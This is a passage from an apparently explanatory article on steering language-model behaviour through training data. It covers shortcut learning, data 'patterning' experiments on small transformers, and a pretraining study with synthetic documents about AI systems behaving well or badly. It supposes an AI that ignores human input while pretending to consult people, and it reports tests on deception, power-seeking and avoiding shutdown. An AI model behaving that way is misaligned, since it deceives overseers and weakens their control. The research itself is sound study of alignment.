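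They name some patterns in real data that could provide dangerous shortcuts. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Another is that people often make worse decisions than a very capable AI system would. A system that learned this might start ignoring human input while appearing to consult people. Pruning and other compression methods could make the problem worse, because they trade accuracy for simplicity.

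This argument is about what could happen. It assumes that gradient descent follows the posterior, that the prior's contribution cancels, and that aligned behaviour has the higher λ, which nobody can yet check in a large model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has worked so far and may continue to work. They reply that engineers built early steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents.

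If the argument is right, a designer has more control through the data than through the prior. In the earlier example, the posterior switched to the accurate solution at 671,000 examples, and a billion-to-one prior moved the switch by only 3 per cent. Suppose the loss gap of 0.001 nats comes from one example in a thousand, on which the shortcut's loss is one nat higher. Doubling the share of such examples doubles the loss gap, and if the λ gap stays the same, the switch then comes at about 317,000 examples. To increase that share, the designer has to know where the shortcut fails.

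### Choosing data to select a mechanism

*Patterning* addresses the harder case in which the wanted and unwanted solutions agree on all the training data. It relies on susceptibilities, which measure how fast some property of the posterior changes as a training example gets more weight. The property can be the estimated λ of one solution. If a matrix χ holds these rates, a small change dh in the weights of the examples changes the properties by

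dμ = χ dh.

The method solves this equation for the smallest dh that produces the desired change dμ. When two solutions compete, this roughly means giving more weight to examples that raise λ more for the unwanted solution than for the wanted one.

The main experiment used small transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. A network can check the nesting, or it can just check that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but bad nesting, so both methods classify every training example correctly. Only networks that check the nesting classify the excluded strings correctly, so testing on those strings shows which method a network learned.

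The researchers measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and identified two informative kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings would be correct without an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have one extra pair of opening or closing brackets, and for most of their length they have more brackets closed than opened. They added strings of each kind to the training data and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

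| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings added to the training data, all 100 networks learned to count. Both methods reject every added string, so the strings contained no direct evidence about which method was right. Adding them still changed what the networks did on inputs whose correct answer the training data didn't determine.

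Steering towards correct nesting was less successful. The researchers meant the "almost equal" strings to raise the λ of the counting solution, but estimates of λ fell for both solutions. They fell further for nesting, so the effect was in the right direction, but only by accident. *Patterning* suggests that the changes to the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. In this task, adding a few labelled strings like "))((" would presumably have been simpler. The method is of interest when a designer cannot produce such examples.

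A second experiment used a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. Such models develop an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that continues repeated phrases. For example, after "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit makes "cat" more likely to follow a later "the". The researchers multiplied the training weight of tokens associated with this pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. At 0, the circuit almost never formed. At 4, it formed earlier, and the models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

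These models are very small, and estimating susceptibilities takes a lot of computation. No one has yet tested whether the measured properties are linked to anything a safety researcher would care about.

### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried a cruder change to the data on a much larger scale. They tested whether training on so much text about AI systems behaving badly makes a language model behave worse. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

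The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering the model an aligned and a misaligned action. A language model wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, with roughly 2,800 documents of each type per question, but not those in the 1,503 questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

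| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples had a large effect, including on the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, since adding more of them made no difference on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The questions also have only two possible answers, and the models are too weak to test on long, realistic tasks.

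All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with aligned examples chose the misaligned action on 9 per cent of the article questions, and the unfiltered model on 34 per cent. Unexpectedly, the model with misaligned examples also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

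The aligned examples lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. They did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly misaligned after further training on narrowly unsafe data.

The effect survived post-training, but this is weak evidence that it is robust, because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests from users, whereas the test questions are about deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. Post-training therefore did little to confirm or contradict what the models had learned about those subjects.

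### Is it a prior or just data?

Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mixture of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a pretrained model produces when it plays a given character. A sceptic could say that their work is data design under another name, because they edited a training set and never wrote down a prior. They also describe the field as the study of data curation.

Bayes' rule does not distinguish between a prior and information learned from earlier data. The posterior after one batch of data is the prior for the next, and updating in two steps gives the same result as updating once on everything. A pretrained model can therefore be a prior for later training, as it is in the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A prior can also act like data, as in the clinical prior of Yang and colleagues, which amounted to 40 invented patients at each sampled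 input.

Treating the pretrained model as a prior gives testable predictions. If post-training updated every model by the same likelihood, the difference in log-odds between two models would stay the same. The difference between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned examples was 2.1 nats before post-training and 1.7 nats afterwards. These figures are fairly close, although both are averages over questions and the second used a different prompt.

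The order of the data also mattered, contrary to the Bayesian prediction that the posterior does not depend on it. In the pretrained models, 500 million tokens of synthetic text near the end of training had a larger effect than ten times as much spread throughout. After post-training, the model trained on aligned examples only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on them throughout. Gradient descent seems to give recent data extra weight, so later training might erase a pretrained disposition faster than Bayes' rule implies. Tice and colleagues leave open whether the effect would survive more extensive post-training aimed at the same behaviour.
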